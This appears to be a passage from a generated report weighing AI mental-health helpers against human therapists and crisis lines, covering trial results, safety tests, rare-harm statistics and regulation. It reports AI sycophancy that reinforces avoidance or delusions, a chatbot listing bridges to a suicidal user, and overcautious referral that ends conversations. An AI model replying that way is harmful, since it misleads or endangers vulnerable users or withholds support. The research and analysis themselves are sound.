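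Results for other problems are similar. In *Guided and unguided internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety disorder*, Mechler, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024) found effect sizes of 1.07 with guidance and 0.61 without it, compared with a waiting list. The 0.46 difference had disappeared six months later. Hlynsson and colleagues expected feedback to provide the same advantage in their later Stockholm trial, but it did not. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* found that guidance added 0.26 across ten trials.

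Helpers may be useful mainly because they keep people from giving up on the treatment. In the depression trials, people with a helper completed 76% of the sessions, compared with 54% for people without one. Most of the helpers were students or trained laypeople, and there was no strong evidence that results depended on their qualifications. But people don't always need a helper to persist. In *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy (I-EAET)*, a trial for persistent physical symptoms, therapists sent each guided participant about 16 messages. Guided participants handed in an average of 7.5 homework assignments, compared with 6.8 for unguided participants, a difference that could be due to chance.

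What the course teaches matters too. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021) used 76 trials to estimate what each component adds to an online course. Behavioural activation, which gets people back to rewarding activities, appeared to lower depression scores by a further 1.8 points, while relaxation training appeared to raise them by 1.2. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the trials differed in many other ways. Still, an AI helper that teaches relaxation because users like it may do less good than one that persuades them to meet a friend.

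If an AI could do everything that human helpers do in these courses, it would lower the average depression score by about 0.8 points more than the course alone, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for component studies, a trial would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### AI feedback on a self-guided course

The largest of these AI trials had about half that many people in each group. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to a six-week CBT course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Each week, participants in the course watched a 15-minute video and filled in a form about an upsetting situation and the thoughts and feelings it set off. In the AI version, an animated character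 responded with sympathy and pointed out errors, such as a feeling entered where a thought belonged. In the plain version, the character gave only neutral replies such as "Uh-huh". Participants didn't know which version they had, which is unusual in therapy research.

About half of the participants did the exercise in the first week. By the sixth, the share had fallen to around 30% with the plain course and just over 40% with AI feedback. But this extra practice did not reduce depression. After seven weeks, average scores were 7.9 with AI feedback, 7.8 without it and 8.3 on the waiting list, and neither version was significantly better than waiting.

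Judging by the confidence intervals, AI feedback lowered scores by at most about 0.4 points compared with the plain course, half of what human guidance adds on average. But participants averaged only 8.7 points at the start, and human guidance adds little for people with such mild symptoms. AI feedback might do more for people who are more depressed.

So and colleagues also report a more favourable result. Of the people in the AI group who had attended at least three of the six sessions, a smaller share were above the cut-off for probable depression three months later than on the waiting list. This comparison is biased towards the AI because it leaves out people who lost interest in the course but keeps everyone on the waiting list who had symptoms.

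The technology was also old. The program compared what users wrote with 28,718 earlier records and was not an LLM. The trial appears to date from 2015, based on its ethics approval number.

But a trial of generative AI had a similar result. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, people used either an AI-supported CBT tool or digital workbooks on their own for six weeks. The AI users engaged more with the exercises, but their clinical outcomes were no better. Those who used the personalised features more had a larger fall in anxiety, but they may simply have been more motivated.

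More practice didn't produce better outcomes, possibly because too few additional people practised to change the average much. If doing the exercises lowers a person's depression score by three points, and an AI gets another 10 people in every 100 to do them, the group's average score falls by only 0.3 points. An AI that keeps people practising could be worth having at such a low cost, but to change the average much, it would need to persuade many more people or make the practice more effective.

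### Two AI therapies that tied

The Stockholm group has also tested AI as the therapist. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to CBT from an AI, psychodynamic therapy from an AI, or a waiting list. A smartphone app running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet delivered the treatment over four weeks. One part of the system planned the treatment, and another checked each reply against the treatment protocol before the user saw it. The CBT version included exposure, while the psychodynamic version encouraged people to notice recurring patterns in their relationships and the feelings beneath their anxiety.

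The main outcome was the same 68-point social anxiety questionnaire as in the feedback trial.

| | Psychodynamic AI | CBT AI | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall after four weeks | 9.6 points | 8.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Within-group (pre–post) effect size | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Effect size against waiting list after four weeks | 0.43 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) | – |
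| Effect size against waiting list one month later | 0.65 (significant) | 0.51 (not significant) | – |

People improved with both AI therapies, but people on the waiting list also improved a lot, and neither therapy was significantly better than waiting when treatment ended. Without the waiting list for comparison, both therapies would have looked effective. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the weekly questionnaires may have prompted people to notice and face what they were avoiding, but they could not test this.

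A month later, only users of the psychodynamic version were significantly less anxious than people on the waiting list. This is weak evidence that it worked better than the CBT version, because the analysis compared final scores and the psychodynamic group was already 2.3 points less anxious than the waiting list before treatment. Relative to their starting scores, the psychodynamic group improved about 5.6 points more than the waiting list, and the CBT group improved about 6.2 points more.

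The follow-up result is uncertain for other reasons too. The researchers' stated method was to make comparisons with the waiting list only at the end of treatment, and they had not publicly registered an analysis plan before collecting data. By the follow-up, 14 of the 34 people in the psychodynamic group and 11 of the 34 in the CBT group had stopped answering.

The similar results of these two very different therapies do not support the Dodo bird verdict, because that verdict concerns treatments that work, and this trial did not show that the therapies were effective at the end of treatment. Two sugar pills would also have similar results, but that would not be evidence that they shared a powerful ingredient.

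The trial was also too small to show that the two therapies were equally effective. With 34 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or larger. The estimated difference favoured the psychodynamic version by 3.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from a large advantage for that version, roughly 10 points, to a 3.5-point advantage for CBT.

Nobody knows how different the two treatments were in practice, either. The app encrypted the conversations, so the researchers couldn't check whether the CBT users tried any exposure or whether the psychodynamic AI stuck to its approach. In the large German trial of the same two therapies, independent raters used videotapes to confirm that the therapists delivered the treatments as intended.

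Users' alliance ratings were high from the first week and rose to about 25 out of 30 for the psychodynamic AI and 24 for the CBT one. These scores came from people who were still taking part, and those who disliked the AI may have left. Even so, a high alliance score evidently doesn't guarantee that a treatment will work better than a waiting list.

Users diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism finished with anxiety scores about 6.6 points higher than other users, after adjustment for starting scores. Hlynsson and colleagues think these users may need more structure or some human support. But the analysis left out the waiting-list group, so people with these diagnoses might have improved less whatever they received.

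### Knowing a technique and fitting it to a person

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (2025) compares six LLMs with eight trainee psychotherapists on a written test of behavioural activation. The models' replies to invented patients followed the treatment more closely, with an average rating of 3.3 out of 5 against the trainees' 2.8. After the trainees took a five-hour workshop and the models received the same material, the scores were 4.0 and 3.5. The models dated from spring 2024, and most of the trainees were only in their second year.

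Experienced therapists are a harder test. Lamm and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, had 54 clinicians rate replies to five invented patients in an online CBT programme for persistent physical symptoms. Psychologists who had worked in the programme wrote half of the replies, spending about 18 minutes on each. Llama 3.1, a fairly old model run on the researchers' own equipment, wrote the rest. The clinicians didn't know which replies the model had written.

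The AI averaged 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the psychologists 3.96. Both averaged 4.13 for following the treatment protocol. The psychologists scored slightly higher for helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), and the AI scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). Unlike most of the raters in the previous section, the clinicians could often tell the source of a reply, correctly identifying 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI's.

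Their written comments were more critical of the AI than their scores were. They described its replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathetic, and not challenging enough. A single reply can deserve 4 out of 5 despite these faults, but a patient who gets a generic reply every week may never work on their particular problem.

To fit a technique to someone, a helper first has to learn about them. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) gave 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots the same messages from two invented clients. One client was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the other was depressed and socially anxious. The researchers counted what each helper did.

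| Average per helper, both clients together | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists asked for more detail about twice as often as they made a suggestion, and the chatbots did the reverse. Part of the difference is due to response length. Per 100 words, the chatbots made slightly fewer suggestions than the therapists (0.5 against 0.8), but they asked for detail about a seventh as often (0.24 against 1.7). Asking too few questions therefore looks like a more basic fault than giving too much advice.

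One therapist explained why asking questions matters for the client with disapproving parents. In some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with him would show that the helper had misunderstood the situation. None of the chatbots had asked enough to know whether this was such a family. However, the clients' messages were fixed in advance, so even good questions went unanswered, and the test couldn't show whether asking led to better help.

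*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same pattern in older models. It compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 with human sessions of motivational interviewing that experts had rated as high or low in quality. The share of replies with problem-solving advice was 32 percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for the average human therapist, compared with about 5 points higher in the low-quality human sessions. GPT-4 also asked fewer questions about clients' experiences and started planning earlier in the conversation.

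In other ways the models resembled good therapists, reflecting clients' feelings, needs and strengths back to them more often than the average therapist did. The standard was also unusually strict about advice, because a therapist using motivational interviewing tries to draw solutions out of the client, whereas a CBT therapist is supposed to propose exercises. The clients in full conversations were simulated, and the software that classified the replies was only moderately accurate.

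Instructions changed how the models responded. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask more about experiences, the share of its replies that did so rose from 30% to 57%. A separate instruction cut problem-solving from 48% to 27%. The other models followed such instructions less reliably. A company that builds an AI helper can write these instructions, but someone who turns to a general assistant for support is unlikely to think of doing so.

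Newer models may well ask better questions without prompting, but poor tailoring persisted after the models of 2024. The chatbot that Herbener and colleagues tested often failed to fit a CBT technique to the individual. Some users of the two AI therapies in Stockholm complained that the AI forgot what they had told it or repeated exercises. Better memory could fix those problems, and that would be easy to test.

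### When the AI agrees too readily

An AI's reluctance to challenge users is a harder problem, because users may like it. Lamm and colleagues warn that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, can strengthen a user's existing beliefs and encourage avoidance.

Sycophancy would interfere directly with CBT. Suppose someone who panics on buses has agreed to ride one stop today, then writes that it feels like too much. A sycophantic AI praises them for knowing their limits and suggests a quiet evening. One postponed ride does little harm, and a good therapist might also allow it. But if the AI gives way every time, the person never does any exposure, even though each reply sounds kind and sensible.

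Cognitive restructuring has the same weak point. If someone writes that all their colleagues think they are useless, an AI can say how painful it is to work with people who don't value you, which accepts a belief that may be false. A therapist would acknowledge the pain and then ask what the colleagues had actually said or done. A chatbot in Scholich and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it heard only the first client's side of the quarrel and told him that he deserved to be with someone who respects and supports him.

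Training may encourage this. Many AI models learn partly from people's ratings of individual replies, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that this is why these models offer solutions so quickly. Such ratings could also reward agreement, since a reply that challenges someone is often less pleasant to read, and any benefit comes later.

Sycophancy could also inflate an AI helper's ratings in research. Because the therapeutic alliance includes agreement on tasks, an AI that drops every task the user dislikes could score high on alliance while providing hardly any treatment. Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness.

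Instructions can reduce sycophancy. In the Reddit study by Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 was less agreeable when told to act as a therapist than as a friend. But the study tested single replies, and it is harder to keep encouraging somebody to do an unpleasant exercise for eight weeks. None of the treatment trials in this section measured sycophancy, so nobody knows whether, or how much, it weakened the treatments.

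### Which ingredients an AI can supply

The evidence is strongest for ingredients that fit into a single written reply and weakest for those that depend on what happens between conversations.

| Ingredient | What AI has been shown to supply | What remains untested or unclear | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the technique | Written answers at least as good as those of trainees | Skilled use over a whole course of treatment | Written test of six LLMs and eight trainees |
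| Explanations and exercises | Clear replies that follow a treatment protocol | Whether AI improves on a written course, which already helps without it | Lamm and colleagues on replies; Karyotaki and colleagues on courses without a helper |
| Encouragement to keep practising | More participation in self-guided CBT | Whether it can raise participation enough to reduce symptoms | So and colleagues; the generative AI trial with digital workbooks |
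| Exposure to feared situations | Instructions and planning | Whether people face more of their fears with an AI than with a written course | Hlynsson and colleagues, who could not see what users did |
| Questions and tailoring | Some, but less than therapists; GPT-4 asked more when told to | Whether current models do this well over several weeks | Scholich and colleagues; Chiu and colleagues |
| Challenge | Some alternative views, especially in the role of a therapist | Whether an AI keeps challenging a user who resists, and how far sycophancy weakens treatment | Clinicians' comments on single replies; the Reddit study |
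| Empathy as readers perceive it | Replies that often seem more empathic than professionals' | Whether this helps people recover | Blind ratings, mostly of single replies |
| A bond | Alliance scores similar to those for therapists' written feedback | Whether the bond itself causes improvement | Stockholm feedback trial |
| Expectation of getting better | A believable treatment, though most people find a therapist more credible | Whether lower expectations reduce the benefit | Stockholm feedback trial, which found no visible effect |
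| Accountability | Reminders and follow-up questions | Whether users feel they have to answer to an AI | No direct test |

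## Does the comparison hold for serious harm?

An AI helper could supply most of these ingredients well and still seriously harm a few users. Someone might become more delusional or attempt suicide after a bad reply. Human helpers also fail people in these ways, so a human baseline for harm exists, but it is harder to measure than the baseline for benefit.

### How often people get worse in therapy

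Some patients end therapy worse off than they started. *The effects of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers et al., 2021) pooled 228 trials and estimated that about 5% of patients in therapy deteriorated by a clinically significant amount, compared with 12% to 13% of people in control groups.

The 5% is the share of patients who got worse during therapy for any reason, not just because of the therapy. *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* points out that some patients get worse because of events in their lives, and might have got even worse without help. But a lower overall rate of deterioration with therapy than without it doesn't mean that therapy harms nobody. Suppose 12 in 100 people would deteriorate without treatment, and therapy prevents this in nine of them but harms two others. Five in 100 would then deteriorate, as in the trials.

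These rates are also rough. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* found only 18 trials that reported deterioration, and the 2021 analysis had to estimate the rate for trials that didn't report it. The rates also depend heavily on how deterioration is defined. For depressed young people, *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* gives rates of 6% with therapy and 13% without, counting only changes too large to be measurement error. A critique of that paper, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, estimated that 19% with therapy and 36% without got worse by any amount. On either definition, therapy roughly halves the rate.

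Software can also lower the rate of deterioration. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* found that the odds were 38% lower with an unguided course than in control groups. If 12% of a control group got worse, about 8% would get worse with the course. For mental health apps in general, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) puts deterioration at 6.7%, but only 55 of the 171 trials it identified had reported adverse events.

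An AI helper would be close to typical practice if 6% of its depressed users deteriorated, provided the researchers used the same definition of deterioration. We can infer little from this about suicide or psychosis, which are much rarer than a worse score on a questionnaire.

### Do therapists notice?

There is little good evidence that therapists can see when a patient is getting worse and change course, which should be one advantage of a human helper. *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan et al., 2005) compared therapists' predictions with a questionnaire and a set of rules about expected progress. According to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, the therapists predicted that 3 of 550 patients would deteriorate, and 40 did. The questionnaire was far better at predicting deterioration.

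Predicting a decline is harder than noticing one that has already happened. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009) tested whether therapists at an American university counselling centre noticed. They read the therapists' notes from 70 sessions at which a client's symptom score was much worse than at the first appointment. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned that the client was worse. Another six gave the score without comment, and two recorded an improvement.

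The researchers looked at 41 cases in which the score had risen between consecutive sessions by at least twice the threshold for reliable change. Therapists recorded a deterioration in 13 of them (32%). Some therapists may have noticed a deterioration without recording it, but it would be odd to leave such a large change out of the notes so often.

*Negative effects in psychotherapy* reports that fewer patients deteriorate when a system uses regular questionnaires to alert therapists to patients who are off track. An AI helper could give every user such a questionnaire each week at almost no cost. It would then need to respond well to a bad score, which might mean finding a human who can take over.

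### When a caller is suicidal

For a suicidal person at three in the morning, the realistic alternative to an AI helper is more likely to be a crisis line than a therapist. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called the American crisis line in 2020 and 2021. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves.

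The survey had no comparison group. Counsellors did not invite callers who needed the emergency services, so the survey left out many of the most dangerous calls. Some other callers declined to take part or could not be reached later. The figures show that most of the people interviewed were grateful, but not how many lives the line saved.

Researchers who listened in on calls found more mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes a study by Brian Mishara and colleagues of 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004. On average, callers' states improved during the call. But helpers did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts, and 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself.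 In two others, the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had not.

Another study from the same period looked at callers who had done something to kill themselves just before calling. Helpers started an emergency rescue in only 37.9% of these cases, according to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), which says such findings showed the need for a clear policy on callers in immediate danger.

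Practice may have improved since. In 2014, monitors listened to 241 calls to ten Californian hotlines. Helpers asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls at centres in the national network and in 52% at the others. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* reports that the rate varied considerably between centres. Individual counsellors also differ. In *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, 26% of counsellors on a telephone emergency service said they never asked concrete questions about suicide risk, or did so only if the caller raised the subject. Counsellors with less stigmatising views of depression asked more readily.

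The typical crisis call is helpful, but a minority are bad and a very few are appalling. An AI helper that always asked about suicide would do better in that respect than many of the people who answered these calls. It would not necessarily be safer, because how it responds to the answer matters more than whether it asks.

### Tests of AI replies

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested what models say to people with severe symptoms. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five problems: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. In one, the writer has just lost a job and asks which bridges in New York are tall. An appropriate reply does not name any. In another, the writer believes they are dead, and an appropriate reply tells them they are probably alive.

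Sixteen licensed American therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3.1 all scored below 80%, even with instructions that summarised clinical guidelines. Llama 2, an older model, did much worse. Five commercial chatbots that people use for therapy averaged about 50%, and Noni, from the support platform 7 Cups, gave the user a list of bridges.

The models' performance varied widely by problem, which the overall score doesn't show. They responded appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. None of the language models told the person who believed they were dead that they were alive, though all asked to hear more.

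The human baseline is reasonable but small. Moore and colleagues hired the therapists through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and each therapist replied to only half of the messages. They gave about 80 replies in total, of which roughly six were inappropriate. One of the researchers judged the therapists' replies and GPT-4o judged the models', though GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. The criteria were also strict. A reply that gently explored the belief and left the correction for later would have failed, though some clinicians might defend it. But the therapists faced the same criteria and rarely failed.

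Moore and colleagues also tested for stigma by asking models whether they would, for instance, work closely with a person described as having schizophrenia. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer to 38% of these questions and the largest Llama model to 75%. The human baseline for this test was a survey of the American public, not therapists. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the public towards depression and about as much towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. The result therefore can't show that models are more prejudiced than therapists. A model's answer about a hypothetical colleague also may not predict how it treats a user.

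*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) had a much broader human baseline. It used the SIRI-2, a training test that presents 24 remarks by suicidal patients, each followed by two possible clinician replies. The test-taker rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between the test-taker's ratings and those of suicide experts, so lower is better. Earlier studies had given the test to many kinds of professionals.

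| Test-taker | SIRI-2 score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| US counsellors with a master's degree, after suicide training | 41.0 |
| US doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Belgian crisis-line volunteers | 47.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| US counsellors with a master's degree, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 |

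Claude was better at rating replies than every professional group that McBain and colleagues list, and ChatGPT was about as good as people who answer crisis calls. But this skill doesn't guarantee that a model will give good replies. Moore's team found that GPT-4o reliably judged narrow questions about replies but often replied badly itself. All three models in McBain's study also rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. A model with that bias might rate its own dangerous reply as appropriate.

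The two studies are therefore consistent. Models matched or beat many professionals on a test of judgement, but did clearly worse than therapists when they had to reply to someone with a delusion.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are not error rates for current systems, but later evidence suggests which weaknesses to look for. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) concludes that chatbots agree well with clinicians when the risk is very low or very high, but make mistakes in between. In one study it covers, chatbots rated the most urgent cases among veterans as less urgent than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent cases as more urgent. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

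*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) describes a test in which models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. Real users may often only hint at their delusions. The review also warns that most tests start a new chat, although replies can get worse as a conversation goes on.

### Reported cases and established causes

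Tests show what a model can say, but not how often it says it to real people or what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI's figure of about 1.2 million users in suicidal crisis each week doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those crises or made them worse. The figure comes from the company's own classifiers, and Diel and colleagues note that nobody has verified it independently.

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles about 36 cases in which people linked a chatbot to a mental health crisis or a death. Moore and colleagues mention Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide in February 2024, arguably at the suggestion of a Character.AI chatbot. Several families have sued AI companies after suicides. According to Diel and colleagues, no court has ruled on the allegations in these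 lawsuits.

A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is good evidence of a dangerous fault, whatever else contributed to the death. But we can't determine from a count of such cases whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. The American suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000 people. Among 100 million chatbot users with that rate, about 14,200 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it shortly before. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 142 deaths. The additional deaths would be very hard to pick out from the others, and the prevented ones wouldn't appear in newspapers or lawsuits.

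It remains unclear how often chatbots give harmful replies and whether those replies make users' mental health worse, according to a review by Diel and colleagues. The review found 119 articles on possible harms, but only 29 were empirical studies of chatbots as mental health support. Of those, 18 tested replies to invented messages and just two analysed conversations between patients and chatbots. One survey suggested that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. In another, cited by Moore and colleagues, 9% of people with a mental health condition who had used an LLM for support reported dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies.

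The evidence on "AI psychosis" is even thinner. Of the seven articles in the review, six were theoretical and the seventh tested models on invented conversations. A causal link is plausible, because a model that agrees too readily can confirm a delusion. But people in early psychosis also look for explanations of what is happening to them, and many now ask a chatbot, so the delusion may come before the chatbot use. *Digital Adverse Events* argues that the label "AI-induced psychosis" implies a causal link that the evidence doesn't support.

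Lonely and depressed people depend more on chatbots emotionally, but this correlation does not show whether the distress or the dependence came first. In a study that followed 3,843 adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 people, those who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect.

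Diel and colleagues looked only for harms and left out studies of benefits, so their review can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. It shows that harm remains unproven mostly because suitable studies are lacking.

### Why averages mislead

Treatment trials can't establish whether the comparison holds for serious harm, partly because they often exclude the people most at risk. The Therabot trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Such a trial can show that the average user becomes less depressed, but not how the app affects people with delusions.

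Even without such exclusions, most studies are too small to rule out a meaningful rate of serious harm. Suppose an AI helper has 300 conversations and nothing serious goes wrong. If the true rate of serious events were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual 95% convention, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a week would have 10,000 serious events each week.

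After *n* conversations with no event, the upper limit on the event's rate is about 3 / *n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without an event. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the therapy chatbot Ash, drew on 20,000 real conversations. If no event occurred in a sample of that size, the upper limit would be 0.015%.

Small samples can also miss serious failures by human helpers. In Mishara's study, the helper told the caller to die in 4 of 1,431 calls, or 0.28%. At that rate, a researcher who monitored 300 calls would have a 43% chance of hearing no such call and might conclude that the failure never occurred. A trial would need about 17,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI helper had halved the rate to 0.14%.

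An ordinary sample may also contain hardly anyone in danger. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, there is a 64% chance that a random group of 300 users will include none of them. The AI's perfect safety record would then reflect the absence of such users. Researchers can avoid this by testing AI on many crisis messages, as Moore and colleagues did, but then they have to guess how often real users write such messages.

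Average quality is no substitute for these numbers, because a few large errors hardly change an average and one of them may be the reply that a suicidal person gets. Claude's ratings on the SIRI-2 correlated almost perfectly with the experts' (0.96), yet 5 of the 47 ratings that McBain and colleagues could compare with the range of expert opinion were far outside it.

### One fault, many users

Two helpers can have the same error rate but pose different risks. If 10,000 people each describe a delusion to a human helper who has a 7% chance of replying badly, roughly the therapists' rate in Moore's study, about 700 get a bad reply. If those 700 then turn to a second helper with the same error rate, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, about 49 get another bad reply.

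Now suppose all 10,000 use the same AI model, and it always fails on a wording that 700 of them use. The error rate is again 7%, but asking a second time doesn't help, so all 700 get two bad replies.

Real models are not quite so consistent. When McBain's team repeated the SIRI-2, Gemini's ratings changed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.73 between attempts. But the correlation was 0.98 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Claude, so they mostly repeated their mistakes. Switching to another company's product may not help either, since every language model Moore and colleagues tested failed on the case of the person who believed they were dead.

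Human errors aren't fully independent. Helpers who learned from the same manual may overlook the same things, and the failure to ask about suicide in half of the monitored calls was evidently a widespread habit. Still, practice differed enough between centres and counsellors that a second call could go much better than the first. A new version of an AI model, by contrast, can introduce a fault for all its users on the same day.

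The reply to this worry is that a company can also correct a model everywhere at once. If it finds that its model lists bridges for suicidal users, it can fix that for millions of people in one update. Human services have to retrain staff person by person, and training at one crisis centre doesn't change what helpers say at another. The results are also uneven. In the studies that McBain and colleagues collected, suicide training improved American counsellors' SIRI-2 scores from 54.7 to 41.0, but those of school staff only from 52.9 to 49.9.

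This is a real advantage, but somebody has to find the fault first. A repeated fault should be easier to find than a scattered one, provided that the company reviews conversations and learns what happened to users afterwards, which it usually can't see. An update also doesn't help people who have already encountered the fault, and it may not work. OpenAI added protections to ChatGPT in October 2025 to keep harmful conversations from escalating, but Diel and colleagues report that early independent analyses still found risks.

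Correcting for missed emergencies can also go too far. Many chatbots respond to any mention of suicide by ending the discussion and giving a crisis line number. McBain and colleagues think such referrals may help but can also waste a chance to support someone who has just opened up. A model as cautious as GPT-4o was with the veterans would miss fewer emergencies, but it would also tell many people to go to hospital when they didn't need to.

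## Should an AI helper have to meet a fixed standard or match typical human practice?

A regulator could keep an AI helper off the market until it recognises nearly every suicidal user, or allow it as soon as it recognises as many as the average counsellor does. Waiting for near-perfect recognition protects users from a dangerous product but withholds the product from people who have nothing better. An AI that only matched the average counsellor might be available years earlier, but evidence from crisis lines suggests it would often fail even to ask about suicide.

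### The case for typical practice

People who can't have an AI helper may not see a therapist instead. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked its outside advisers to consider an imaginary patient with major depression who has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try an AI therapist at home (*24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). If the FDA rejects the product because a good therapist would do better, this patient will still go without a therapist.

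Delaying even a mediocre product deprives some people of help. If an AI helper gets six more people in every 100 to respond, and a million untreated people would use it each year, then each year its developer spends improving it before release means 60,000 fewer people respond. Business groups naturally stress this harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools, though it accepts that rules can err in either direction.

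Asking more of machines can also be a double standard. In the invented trial, a weak therapist's patients had a response rate of 34%. That therapist can keep practising, because licensing boards check training and conduct but not how many patients recover. If a regulator rejected an AI helper with a response rate of 40%, a patient who went to the weak therapist instead would be less likely to respond to treatment. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, cautioned the agency's advisers against expecting perfection and compared AI therapy to self-driving cars, where human performance is the benchmark.

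### The case for a fixed standard

Typical practice includes failures that hardly anyone would defend. When clients at one counselling centre had clearly got worse, their therapists recorded it in only about a third of cases, and crisis-line helpers did not ask half of their callers about suicidal thoughts. An AI helper that did the same would match typical practice, but software could easily ask every user about suicide and give everyone a weekly symptom questionnaire, so it seems perverse to accept the same failures from it.

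A large company can also afford a higher standard than a therapist can. A safety study that costs $10 million adds $1 per person to a product with 10 million users, while no therapist with 50 patients a year could pay for one. Demanding the study from the company is reasonable because a single fault can reach all those users. But this argument only supports requiring stronger evidence from AI helpers. It doesn't show that their results must be better than a therapist's. Small developers would struggle to afford even the evidence, as the head of one small software company complained at the FDA meeting.

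Another reason for caution is that a company may earn more if people keep chatting, whether or not they recover. The FDA's advisers listed commercial incentives and overuse among the risks. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, told them that insurers fear generative AI will increase engagement without clinical value. Private therapists also earn more when patients keep coming, but unlike a company, they can't test thousands of versions of a conversation to find the one that brings people back.

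Human therapists are also accountable to their patients, who can complain to a licensing board or sue if a therapist behaves badly. One of the FDA advisers asked whether the developer of an AI, the clinician who recommends it or the patient would be responsible for its mistakes. Jacobson thought the developer should be mainly responsible when the tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, said the organisations that deploy AI usually bear the liability in practice, because technology companies have nothing like malpractice insurance. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that companies would use FDA authorisation to protect themselves from claims by injured users.

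An AI helper and a therapist with the same response rate don't offer the same protection if only the therapist can be held accountable. But a higher performance standard is an odd remedy for that, because it compensates nobody when something goes wrong. Clear liability and compulsory insurance would address the problem more directly and give developers a reason to find faults early.

### Letting the alternative decide, or dropping the comparison

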